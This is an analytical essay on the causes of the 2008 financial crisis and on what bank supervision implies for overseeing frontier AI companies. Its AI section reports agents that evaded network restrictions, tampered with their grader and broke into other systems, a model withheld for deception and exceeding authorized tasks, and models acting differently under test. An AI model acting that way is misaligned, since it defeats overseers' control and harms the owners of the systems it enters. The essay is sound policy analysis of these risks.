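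The timing is also a problem for Wallison's argument. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, found that the government did far more to loosen lending after the Second World War than in the run-up to the crisis. Federal programs backed almost half of new mortgages in the 1950s, and by the late 1960s the average down payment on a veteran's loan was around 2%. In Massachusetts, where the researchers had detailed records, down payments barely changed after the Clinton administration began its homeownership campaign in 1994. Private securitizations accounted for 68% of foreclosures in 2007, when the crisis started, but their share fell to 23% by 2010 as the recession spread to other borrowers.

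The British government commissioned a review from Adair Turner, who had become chairman of the FSA in September 2008. *The Turner Review*, published in March 2009, puts more weight on mistaken beliefs than the American reports do. Turner described three assumptions behind the old approach: that liquid markets bring large benefits, that markets are rational enough to justify deregulation, and that officials can never be sure enough of a market's irrationality to intervene. The third assumption could keep supervisors from acting even when they suspected a bubble.

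Turner answered that prices can be unpredictable from day to day and still be far too high, and that traders who each act sensibly can together push them too high. In spring 2007, banks' value-at-risk figures were low although the danger to the whole system was high. He also doubted that past prices can always be used to estimate the probability of future ones. If they can't, no rule can guard against everything, and a government rescue may sometimes be the only defense.

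He thought securitization was useful for spreading a regional bank's loans among many investors, and blamed poor regulation of conduits and trading books for much of what went wrong. But he suspected that a bubble in credit would always do more harm than one in shares. When internet shares collapsed in 2000, the losses fell largely on investors who had not borrowed to buy them. Banks buy credit securities mostly with borrowed money, so a fall in prices uses up their capital and they lend less to everyone else.

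Turner was writing for the FSA, and a mistake that everybody shared is a comfortable explanation for a regulator. But the FSA's own auditors found that it had assigned too few people to supervise Northern Rock, and that those people had not used the information they had.

### Levine's argument

In *An autopsy of the US financial system*, Ross Levine (2010) examined five American policies between 1996 and 2006, including the SEC's treatment of rating agencies and the Federal Reserve's decision to let banks cut their capital by buying credit default swaps. He concluded that policymakers kept these policies even as they learned that the policies were destabilizing the financial system. In a companion paper, *The Governance of Financial Regulation* (2010), he argued that the crisis did not mainly result from regulators lacking power or information.

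Levine thought the industry's influence over its regulators explained part of this. According to a summary of a Hoover Institution seminar, he thought it mattered more that the public could not make regulators behave differently, because only the regulators had the information and expertise to judge their work. He proposed a new public body that would have both but could not write rules. It would check the regulators and publish what it found.

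The conduit rule of 2004 supports Levine's argument, since supervisors described its danger and still required very little capital. So does the case of Washington Mutual, where examiners recorded hundreds of findings but kept the bank's rating at 2. Beim's interviews at the New York Fed suggest how such knowledge got lost before it reached senior officials.

AIG fits Levine's argument badly. The Office of Thrift Supervision had the authority to act but did not understand the collateral terms, and the firms that supplied information for the Joint Forum's 2005 study did not know how much protection their common insurer had sold. Levine's argument also depends on what counts as knowing about a problem. The supervisors knew in 2004 that conduits could pass losses to banks, but they also had records showing that such losses had been tiny. They may have gone ahead because they expected the danger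 to stay small, but their documents don't make clear whether they believed this or found it convenient.

### What securitization managers did with their own homes

It also matters whether the banks' staff knew that a crash was coming. If they knew and sold the securities anyway, bad incentives were to blame and better ones might have prevented the crisis. If they did not know, even honest answers to a supervisor's questions would have been wrong.

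Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at how such people bought and sold their own homes. They drew 400 mid-level managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the registration list for the securitization industry's 2006 conference in Las Vegas. They compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law, using public records of every home each person bought or sold between 2000 and 2010. Someone who expected a crash would at least have avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one.

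| In 2005, per 100 homeowners | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought another home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

The managers bought more and sold less than either comparison group, though the gap in purchases was statistically significant only with the analysts. That gap was even wider in Southern California, where the bubble was larger than in New York. The managers' trades from 2000 to 2010 reduced the value of their portfolios by about 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' trades did. Managers at firms that sold mortgage securities did worse than managers at firms that bought them, the opposite of what one would expect if the sellers had known better.

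Bonuses could explain some of the buying, since the managers' reported incomes rose by 37% during the boom and the analysts' by 16%. But people who expected their bonuses to vanish should have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, and the managers did not. The managers sold somewhat more homes in 2007 and 2008, mostly after losing their jobs. The study had no data on whether anyone had bet against housing in another way.

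The study tests whether these managers expected a general fall in house prices, not whether they knew the loans were bad. A trader could think a pool of loans was garbage, as some wrote in emails that later came out in lawsuits, and still believe rising house prices would cover the losses. The study also notes that incentives can shape beliefs, because people find it easy to be optimistic about a market that pays their bonuses.

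### What the banks' own forecasts contained

Foote and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta, looked at what analysts inside the banks had predicted. In August 2005 Lehman Brothers published these estimates for a pool of new subprime loans:

| House prices | Probability | Loss on the loans |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
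| Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% | 5.6% |
| Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

Weighted by probability, the losses in Lehman's scenarios average 6.0%. By 2012, analysts expected losses of about 22% on loans of this kind, after prices had fallen further than in Lehman's worst case. So the bank had a good idea of how the loans would respond to falling prices, but wrongly thought a fall was unlikely. If it had swapped the probabilities of the middle and worst cases, the average loss would have been 11.2%. Analysts at JPMorgan made the same mistake for longer. They were still reporting signs of stabilization in early 2007, though by November one of their titles began with "UGLY!"

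The 2012 paper "Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?" concludes that a shared belief in rising house prices, rather than deceit by insiders, explains the crisis. It argues that investors had detailed data on the loans, including which borrowers had not proved their incomes, and that the firms closest to the business lost the most. By June 2008 Citigroup had lost $42.9 billion on mortgages, UBS $38.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $37.1 billion. The biggest winner, the hedge fund manager John Paulson, made $15 billion although he had never traded mortgages before. He based his bet on a chart showing that prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their long-term trend.

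The incentive explanation has defenders. Credit Slips' *Why Housing?* (2012) summarizes a paper arguing that the bubble grew because private securitization displaced securitization by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. On that account, middlemen exploited what borrowers and investors could not see. Also, a trader who collected bonuses from 2004 to 2006 might have profited overall even if the firm failed. MacKenzie found that CDO managers drove out the investors who used to check the loans, which points to weak incentives even without fraud. But when Greenspan expressed "shocked disbelief" at lenders' conduct, he assumed that they had failed to protect their shareholders from a danger they could see, and the evidence on homes and forecasts suggests that many saw little danger.

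Judging by the Lehman table, regulators who demanded the banks' best forecasts would have been given an estimated 5% chance of disaster. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that mistakes made with other people's money do not absolve mortgage regulators of blame, and the table supports this objection. A trader can ignore a 5% risk, but Basel II was meant to let banks survive all but one year in a thousand, so a supervisor who accepted every number in the table still had reason to demand more capital.

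### Spain

Some supervisors required more capital even though their forecasts were no better. The Bank of Spain treated assets in a conduit as if the sponsoring bank owned them. A Spanish bank that moved €10 billion of company loans into a conduit still needed €800 million of capital, compared with €80 million under the 2004 American rule. Spanish banks therefore sponsored hardly any conduits. No Spanish bank appears among the 20 institutions with the largest subprime losses in the June 2008 list that Foote and colleagues reproduce.

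From 2000 the Bank of Spain also made banks set money aside in good years for losses that had not yet appeared. Under the version in force from 2004, the addition to the reserve each year was:

Addition = *α* × growth in loans + *β* × total loans − losses recognized that year on specific loans

The Bank of Spain set *α* and *β* for six classes of loan, using its records of past losses. For ordinary company loans they were 1.8% and 0.65%. If a bank's company loans grew from €10 billion to €12 billion and it recognized €20 million of losses, it added €94 million to the reserve: €36 million for the growth in loans, plus €78 million for the total, minus the €20 million of losses. If lending then stopped growing and losses reached €200 million, the bank drew €122 million from the reserve instead of taking it out of profits. The reserve could not exceed 1.25 × *α*, or 2.25% of these loans. For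 this bank the limit was €270 million, and two such years would almost empty a full reserve.

The reserves helped at first. At the end of 2007 they equaled about 1.3% of the banks' assets. In a 2017 paper, Gabriel Jiménez and three co-authors found that banks with larger reserves lent more to companies once the crisis began. But the rule had done little to limit credit during the boom, because companies that got less from one bank borrowed from another.

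Spain's disaster came from lending that involved no new product. Loans to builders and property developers grew about sixfold between 2000 and 2008, to roughly €470 billion, over 40% of annual output. When prices fell, the savings banks that had made many of these loans collapsed. In 2012 the government nationalized Bankia, a merger of seven of them, and borrowed about €41 billion from the other eurozone countries to rescue its banks. By the end of 2013, 13.6% of all bank loans were in arrears. If a bank with that share of loans in arrears recovers half of what those borrowers owe, it loses 6.8% of its loans, three times the maximum size of the reserve for company loans.

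Spanish supervisors had warnings about the property boom. In May 2006 the Bank of Spain's inspectors wrote to the economy minister, complaining that the governor was too passive about its risks. Regional politicians also had a strong say in running the savings banks, which made the banks hard to confront. The Bank of Spain had been strict about conduits, where few Spanish banks had a business to lose, but lenient about property, on which much of the economy depended. Incentives seem to explain this pattern better than ignorance does.

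### Canada

Canada limited bank borrowing by capping a bank's assets, including some guarantees, at 20 times its capital, or 23 times with the supervisor's permission. A bank therefore needed at least $5 of capital for each $100 of assets, or about $4.35 with permission, however safe the assets looked. Supervisors also expected banks to hold capital equal to 10% of risk-weighted assets, above the international minimum of 8%. No Canadian bank failed in the crisis, and the government did not have to buy shares in any of them.

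The limit did not keep every bank out of trouble. The Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce (CIBC) is nineteenth on the list of subprime losses, at $6.5 billion, and had to raise almost C$3 billion from investors in January 2008. A leverage limit does not restrict what a bank buys, and CIBC had bought the kind of CDO slice that caused losses at Citigroup.

It also did not protect investors outside the banks. In August 2007 buyers abandoned about C$32 billion of commercial paper from Canadian conduits that banks did not sponsor. Many of these conduits had sold protection on super-senior slices. Their liquidity lines paid out only in a "general market disruption", and Canadian rules required banks to hold no capital against such lines. Because the terms were so narrow, the losses stayed out of the banks. Most of the banks that had written the lines refused to pay, and investors waited until 2009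 for a restructuring.

Several other things could explain why Canadian banks did well. Lenders had to insure any mortgage above 80% of a home's value, mostly with a government agency, and subprime loans were a small part of the market. The banks got much of their money from ordinary depositors, which economists at the IMF considered one of the main reasons for their resilience. House prices dipped only briefly, so the loans were never tested by a fall like the one in the United States. The government also bought about C$69 billion of insured mortgages from the banks to give them cash. The leverage limit probably helped, but we cannot tell how much from one country that differed in so many other ways.

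### India

The Reserve Bank of India wrote its securitization rules in February 2006, before the product became important there. A bank that sold loans had to spread its profit over the life of the securities instead of recording it at once, which removed the "paper profits" that American examiners had complained about. The bank also had to deduct any first-loss support from its capital. It had to hold capital against the full amount of a liquidity line, so a $100 million line required $9 million of capital at India's 9% minimum, compared with $800,000 under the American rule of 2004. The central bank also raised the risk weight on commercial property loans from 100% to 125% in 2005 and 150% in 2006, and did not allow credit default swaps until 2011.

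Indian banks had few losses on American mortgages. The main scare came in September 2008, when customers of ICICI Bank lined up to withdraw money after learning that its British subsidiary held about $80 million of Lehman Brothers bonds. The Reserve Bank announced that ICICI was sound, and the withdrawals stopped.

India's securitization rules probably deserve little credit for keeping its banks out of American subprime debt. Government-owned banks held about 70% of the banking system's assets, capital controls made it difficult to buy foreign securities, and banks had to keep about a quarter of their deposits in government bonds and similar assets. Under these conditions, Indian banks would have avoided most subprime debt under almost any securitization rule. The higher risk weights on property loans are better evidence of good judgment, because they slowed a boom in ordinary lending that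 had already begun.

India later had a problem similar to Spain's. Its banks lent heavily to power, steel and infrastructure companies, and by March 2018 about 11% of their loans were bad.

### What the strictness cost

The measurable drawbacks of the stricter rules were mostly modest. Spanish banks gave up the small fees that conduits earned. Their reserves lowered reported profits in good years, and accountants objected that setting money aside for losses nobody could yet identify hid a bank's true condition. Canada's limit, like the American leverage ratio, favored risky loans over government bonds. Despite stricter mortgage lending, about 68% of Canadian households owned their homes in 2006, almost the same share as in the United States.

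India's restrictions probably had greater drawbacks. Companies and banks there could not buy protection against a borrower's default until years after it was routine elsewhere, and the market stayed tiny even after it became legal. The 2006 securitization rules also pushed business into deals they did not cover, as the Basel rules had done in America. Banks began selling pools of loans directly to one another, and the Reserve Bank did not close this gap until 2012.

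## What carries over to judging frontier AI risk

Canada's cap on bank borrowing applied whether or not supervisors understood what a bank had bought. In late 2026 no comparable limit applied to the companies that build frontier AI. They mostly decided for themselves which dangers to test for and which results should stop a release, although some were asking for shared rules.

An incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had made the question urgent. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents got around network restrictions, tampered with the program that graded them and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but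 did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

### Safety frameworks and banks' own models

Under a safety framework, an AI developer names dangerous capabilities in advance, tests each new model for them and promises stronger safeguards if the model has them. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company might have to guard it better against theft and misuse before release. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that some models had already crossed such thresholds and that the developers had strengthened their safeguards.

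Banks also estimated their own risk under Basel II, and those with the least capital tended to give the lowest estimates. But a bank had much less freedom than an AI company has:

| | Bank's loan model under Basel II | AI company's safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who estimates the risk | The bank | The company |
| Who decides what the estimate requires | The Basel Committee, through its formula | The company |
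| Who approves the method | The national supervisor | Usually nobody outside |
| Who can change the rules | Governments and supervisors | The company |

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to filling the gap. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. Elsewhere, a company can rewrite its own commitments. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that early versions of the framework at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included commitments to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports. The nearest parallel in banking is from 2012, when JPMorgan Chase ended a breach of its risk limit by adopting a new risk model, though it could not rewrite the capital rule itself.

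Estimates of AI risk are also harder to check. Supervisors could check a trading model against 250 daily results a year and a loan model against about one, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare a forecast with. AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

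Still, a company's own tests can stop a product's release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the model in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

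The closest parallel in banking to OpenAI's decision to hold back a model is AIG's decision in December 2005 to stop insuring CDOs with subprime loans. OpenAI did better because it acted before the product reached customers, while AIG kept the contracts it had already sold. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so keeping to its standards delayed the company by only weeks. A harder test would be a model that failed those standards when OpenAI had no replacement coming and a competitor was ahead. Evidence from German banks indicates that risk estimates slip when lower figures save money, and one decision to hold back a model can't rule out similar drift at OpenAI.

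### The perplexity dispute

The flat 8% capital rule gave banks a number to work around. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a single number for AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and use the results to set shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to guess the next word (strictly, the next piece of a word) in an enormous amount of writing. If it gives the *n* words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, then:

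Loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*

Perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct word a 10% chance has a loss of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10, which is the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely words. If it gives every correct word a 12.5% chance, the loss improves to 2.08 and the perplexity to 8.

A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the measure. They wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

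Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks such as writing code and learns from rewards. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a broad measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

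Kaplan also thinks a company could easily evade the limit by adjusting its training to worsen the measured loss without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier stage. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Shifting research effort to training that the limit doesn't measure would be regulatory arbitrage, as when banks moved safe loans into conduits in response to the 1988 rule.

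Kaplan works for a competitor, but the comparisons are between OpenAI's own models, and the objection seems right. Perplexity is as simple as the leverage ratio but easier to manipulate. To improve its leverage ratio, a bank had to raise capital or shed assets, or at least move them off its balance sheet. Kaplan would also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. After 2008, bank supervisors similarly made banks meet several requirements at once, so that a bank that got around one would still be constrained by another.

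Others have looked for a better quantity to limit. Computing power is easier to count than ability, but companies keep getting more from the same chips. For that reason, a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred perplexity to computing power but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the computing power that a company uses to make AI more capable. A company using 60,000 chips for this purpose under a limit of 40,000 could comply by relabeling 20,000 chips' worth of research as product work. Westover and Sheffield would therefore count doubtful cases as capability work. They note that counting everything a company does would be simplest, but a company that had reached the limit could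 not then use its remaining chips for safety research. The leverage ratio had the same strength and weakness because it counted all assets alike, whatever their risk.

The most successful joint effort before 2008 was the campaign to reduce unconfirmed swap trades. Dealers agreed on what to count, a deadline, and monthly reports to their supervisors. Of these three, AI companies so far have only a proposal for what to count, and it is disputed.

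### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that six METR staff have such access and likens them to resident bank examiners. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, under terms set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

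| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The bank's records, loans and managers | Like an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Publication | Findings stay confidential | Yes, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Yes, though OpenAI can redact confidential material and request delays |
| Power to order changes | Yes, through their agency | No | No |

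Unlike bank examiners, METR cannot force a company to act, but it can publish its findings, which examiners could not do. At Washington Mutual, examiners recorded 545 findings that depositors never saw, and their agency did not use its powers to force the bank to act. Publishing the findings might have achieved more, though it might also have started a run on the bank. Publishing findings about an AI company is safer because it has no depositors to panic.

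METR's first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help its competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

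That right is valuable because readers at least know that something is missing. But they can't check the reasoning and have to trust METR's judgment, much as investors trusted the rating agencies. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that is the kind of evidence readers would most want to see.

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison with bank examiners gives AI evaluators too much credit. In their view, bank supervision works because the bank does not pay its supervisor, and because the supervisor can escalate in known steps from asking questions to giving orders and, finally, to stopping the bank from doing something. They propose paying evaluators from a pooled fund and giving an outsider authority to stop a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents work outside a sandbox (a sealed-off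 test environment). AI companies could set this up by contract, without waiting for a law.

The banking record supports Rosenbacke and colleagues less firmly than they suggest. Washington Mutual's supervisor, which collected fees from the bank, had all of these steps available but used almost none of them over the bank's lending until the losses had begun. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept part of this, since they say the Credit Suisse case shows that supervisors must use their powers as well as hold them. A contract to stop training would probably go unused for the same reasons, unless it also specified in advance what evidence would trigger a stop. Evaluators may also grow deferential. Examiners at the New York Fed did, even though no bank could send them home, and evaluators who depend on a company's consent have more reason to defer.

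### Auditors and the warning from rating agencies

The White House has chosen auditors as its main check. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so each company will choose its auditor before either of them knows what the standards require.

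Auditors could check whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks and whether their boards and safety committees work as described. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was doing this, and found that outside checks concentrated on particular models and on computer security. Results about a model also go out of date quickly, because people find new ways around its safeguards, while a company's decision-making changes slowly.

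But AI companies will choose their own checkers, as the sellers of securities chose rating agencies. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) studies the agencies because it proposes that governments license private regulators for AI. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch between them, and governments would set the results the regulators had to achieve. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time.

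In their history, investors originally paid for ratings. From the 1930s, governments wrote ratings into their rules, and in the 1970s the agencies began charging the issuers. An issuer that bought a rating was by then also buying permission to sell to banks and pension funds. The SEC approved certain agencies from 1973 but did not supervise them, and it shielded them from lawsuits over bad ratings. A 2006 law gave it more authority over the agencies but barred it from regulating how they reached a rating. Clark and Hadfield draw three lessons:

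- Without strong government oversight, private checkers may compete by lowering their standards. After errors damaged its reputation, Standard & Poor's won business back by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors.
- Two firms, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the market, so competition did little to discipline them.
- So many rules depended on the agencies' ratings that no government could credibly threaten to withdraw its approval.

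The accord is exposed to at least the first two problems. If three firms audit the six companies, each has two clients on average, and losing one would cost it half of this business. Clark and Hadfield themselves warn that competition among private regulators is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a given kind of AI.

The third problem has not arisen yet, because no rule rewards a company for a clean audit. It would arise if, for example, governments let audited companies release models sooner.

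Private checking can work when governments supervise the checkers. Clark and Hadfield describe a program in which Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept one private audit of a medical device maker's quality controls, and officials sit in on some of the audits. Participation rose from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, though it was too early to say whether the devices were safer. In aviation, by contrast, the American regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking, and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. One government inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff who certified work on the regulator's behalf, and reviewed the work of nine of them in a year.

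### The case for waiting, then and now

In 1998 and 2005, officials and dealers argued that professionals could look after themselves and that rules would drive business abroad. AI companies take a different public position. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for federal rules that would build on laws in California, New York and Illinois, as the Institute for Security and Technology describes. No big dealer asked Congress for anything similar in 1998. In September OpenAI wrote that the world needs shared standards, including on "when development should slow or stop".

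Some critics compare these statements with what the companies do. Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, who liked some of OpenAI's ideas on auditing and incident reports. But he pointed to a political group, led in part by OpenAI executives, that lobbies for rules the industry prefers. Such suspicion has a precedent in 1995, when six investment banks offered voluntary reports that made legislation seem less urgent. Congress could likewise see less need to legislate because of the accord.

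The argument about foreign competition is now made about AI almost unchanged, with China in place of London. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only so far while they feel they must stay ahead of China. The argument is stronger for AI than it was for swaps, because a lead in AI may matter for national security, while a swap booked in London posed no security threat. But it has the same weakness, which is that harm can cross borders. AIG sold its swaps from London and the American government still paid, and an AI system that escaped human control would not stay in the country that built it. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that rivals have managed to check each other before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

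Some in the industry say companies should get the engineering right and let independent evaluators ask the questions. This resembles Greenspan's faith in private discipline. Governments have often taken a similar view. Gomez and colleagues cite evidence that both Washington and Beijing expected to manage AI's risks as they appeared instead of restricting development in advance. Mehta notes that the Trump administration revoked the previous president's order on AI safety and shifted the federal testing center toward standards and innovation.

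The weakest of the old arguments was that the financial system had survived the shocks of 2001, so it could survive others. The AI version would be that people stopped the agents at OpenAI before they did serious harm, so they could control later systems too. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly rejected that reasoning in September 2026, writing that the outcome gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. Raghuram Rajan raised much the same objection to the argument about finance in 2005, but no official body took it up.

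### Where the comparison breaks down

Lenders, shareholders and swap traders revalued banks every day, and supervisors could watch the prices. Mehta points out that nobody continuously prices the danger an AI company creates. Existing prices for AI companies mostly reflect how fast they are growing. Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, by one estimate, which gives its investors a reason to want speed. But the lack of prices for danger may matter less than it seems, since bank shares and credit default swaps gave little warning before the summer of 2007.

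Banks also had loss records. Lehman Brothers' analysts could estimate from these records fairly well how subprime loans would perform if house prices fell, but not how likely a fall was. Forecasters of AI risk know neither how likely a loss of control is nor how much harm would follow.

The largest difference is that capital can absorb a bank's losses. If capital ran out, a central bank could lend and a government could buy shares. Money cannot reverse the release of a dangerous pathogen, and Mehta observes that AI has no lender of last resort. The case for acting early is therefore stronger in AI than it was in banking, where supervisors could recover from misjudging a single bank.

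Bank supervisors also had legal powers, though they often didn't use them. The American government's powers over AI models are improvised. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary framework for government access to top models before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government was able to stop the models, but it used a law designed for foreign trade. The CFTC was in a similar position in 1998, when it had only a law about grain futures to use in questioning swaps.

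AI insiders are much more worried than bankers were. In 2005, managers who packaged mortgages were buying bigger homes for themselves. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's safety testing, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Insiders can be wrong, and calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. But Lehman's analysts put the chance of a disaster at about 5% in 2005, and some people in AI today would give regulators a higher number.

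Mistaken beliefs did much of the damage before 2008, but ignorance of the danger will be a poor excuse if regulators fail with AI. AI companies say that each would like to go slower but would fall behind if it did so alone. That is a problem of incentives and authority, which agreements and legal powers can address but better forecasts would do little to solve.

### Copying the tools built after 2008

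Several researchers want to adapt the reforms that followed the crisis. Mehta has the most detailed plan, aimed at the models companies use internally. Each model would get three scores:

- Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much harm a misbehaving model could do. It equals *C* × *A* × *R*, where *C* is the computing power used in training. *A* (how independently the model acts) and *R* (how many systems and people it can reach) run from 0 to 1.
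- Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Hours count for less if the testers depend on the company or have limited access.
- The Alignment Robustness Score, from 0 to 1, records how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

A model with a high first score, or low scores on the other two, would need a larger "buffer" of restrictions, such as isolation from the internet, slower deployment and compulsory audits. These restrictions can make an accident less likely but, unlike capital, cannot cover the losses from one.

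The first score has the same weakness as banks' own models, because the company being judged can argue for values that lower it. If *C* is 100 and an outside evaluator sets *A* at 0.8 and *R* at 0.5, the score is 40. If the company argues for 0.6 and 0.3, the score falls to 18, although the model is the same. Mehta expects this and borrows the output floor as a defense. Standard tables would tell any trained evaluator how to choose the values, and companies would publish the standard score beside their own.

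The testing score is harder to inflate. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 500 hours of independent testing count as 500 if the testers have full access to the model's internal workings, but as 100 if they have only the access of an ordinary customer.

Two other features look riskier. A model sealed in a sandbox reaches almost nobody, so its first score is close to zero. Mehta adds a small minimum because reach can grow quickly. The agents at OpenAI were also supposed to be confined, but they got into another company's systems. Bank supervisors made a similar mistake when they gave short credit lines to conduits a 0% weight, assuming the lines would stay as harmless as they looked on paper. The minimum would have to be substantial to avoid repeating that mistake.

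Mehta also defines *A* and *R* relative to the most independent and most widely used models of the day. If a competitor releases a model that acts twice as independently as the current leader, the *A* of every existing model halves and their scores fall, although none of them has become safer. It would be more prudent for their scores to rise, since supervisors learned from value at risk what happens when a measure falls while the danger stays the same or grows.

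Mehta concedes the main objection, that ratios and buffers brought over to AI could look rigorous without the conditions that make them work, and so give false assurance. Mehta proposes treating the scores as experiments and testing them in exercises before relying on them. That is sensible, but Basel II also had a trial run in 2004, and when it produced alarming results, the agencies added safeguards and went ahead.

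The least mathematical part of the plan is the most likely to transfer. Companies would send reports of dangerous abilities and security failures to a government clearinghouse, in a standard format. A central body could see patterns that no single company can. The GAO wanted a central record of derivatives exposures in 1994 for much the same reason, but the agencies called it too expensive. OpenAI's disclosure of its incident prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test transcripts, where it eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

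Companies have begun to publish some figures themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the work of AI research AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates AI's share of the research using ratings from its own models, as the six investment banks of 1995 reported losses that their own models had estimated.

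### Rules that aim at the wrong risk

The best argument against writing AI rules now is that regulators will probably misjudge where the danger is when they write the first ones. Before 2008, much of the worry was about hedge funds, while the worst losses built up elsewhere. If officials had written strict rules in 2003 against the risks they feared most, they might have concentrated on the wrong firms and felt safer as a result.

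AI already offers an example. According to Mehta, most regulation takes effect when a company releases a product, and tools that a company builds only for itself are largely exempt from formal rules. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's internal tests, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered them, however strict. The American testing center concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, which are easier to demonstrate than a loss of control. That focus may turn out to be right, but financial supervisors in 2005 also spent most of their effort on the problem they could count.

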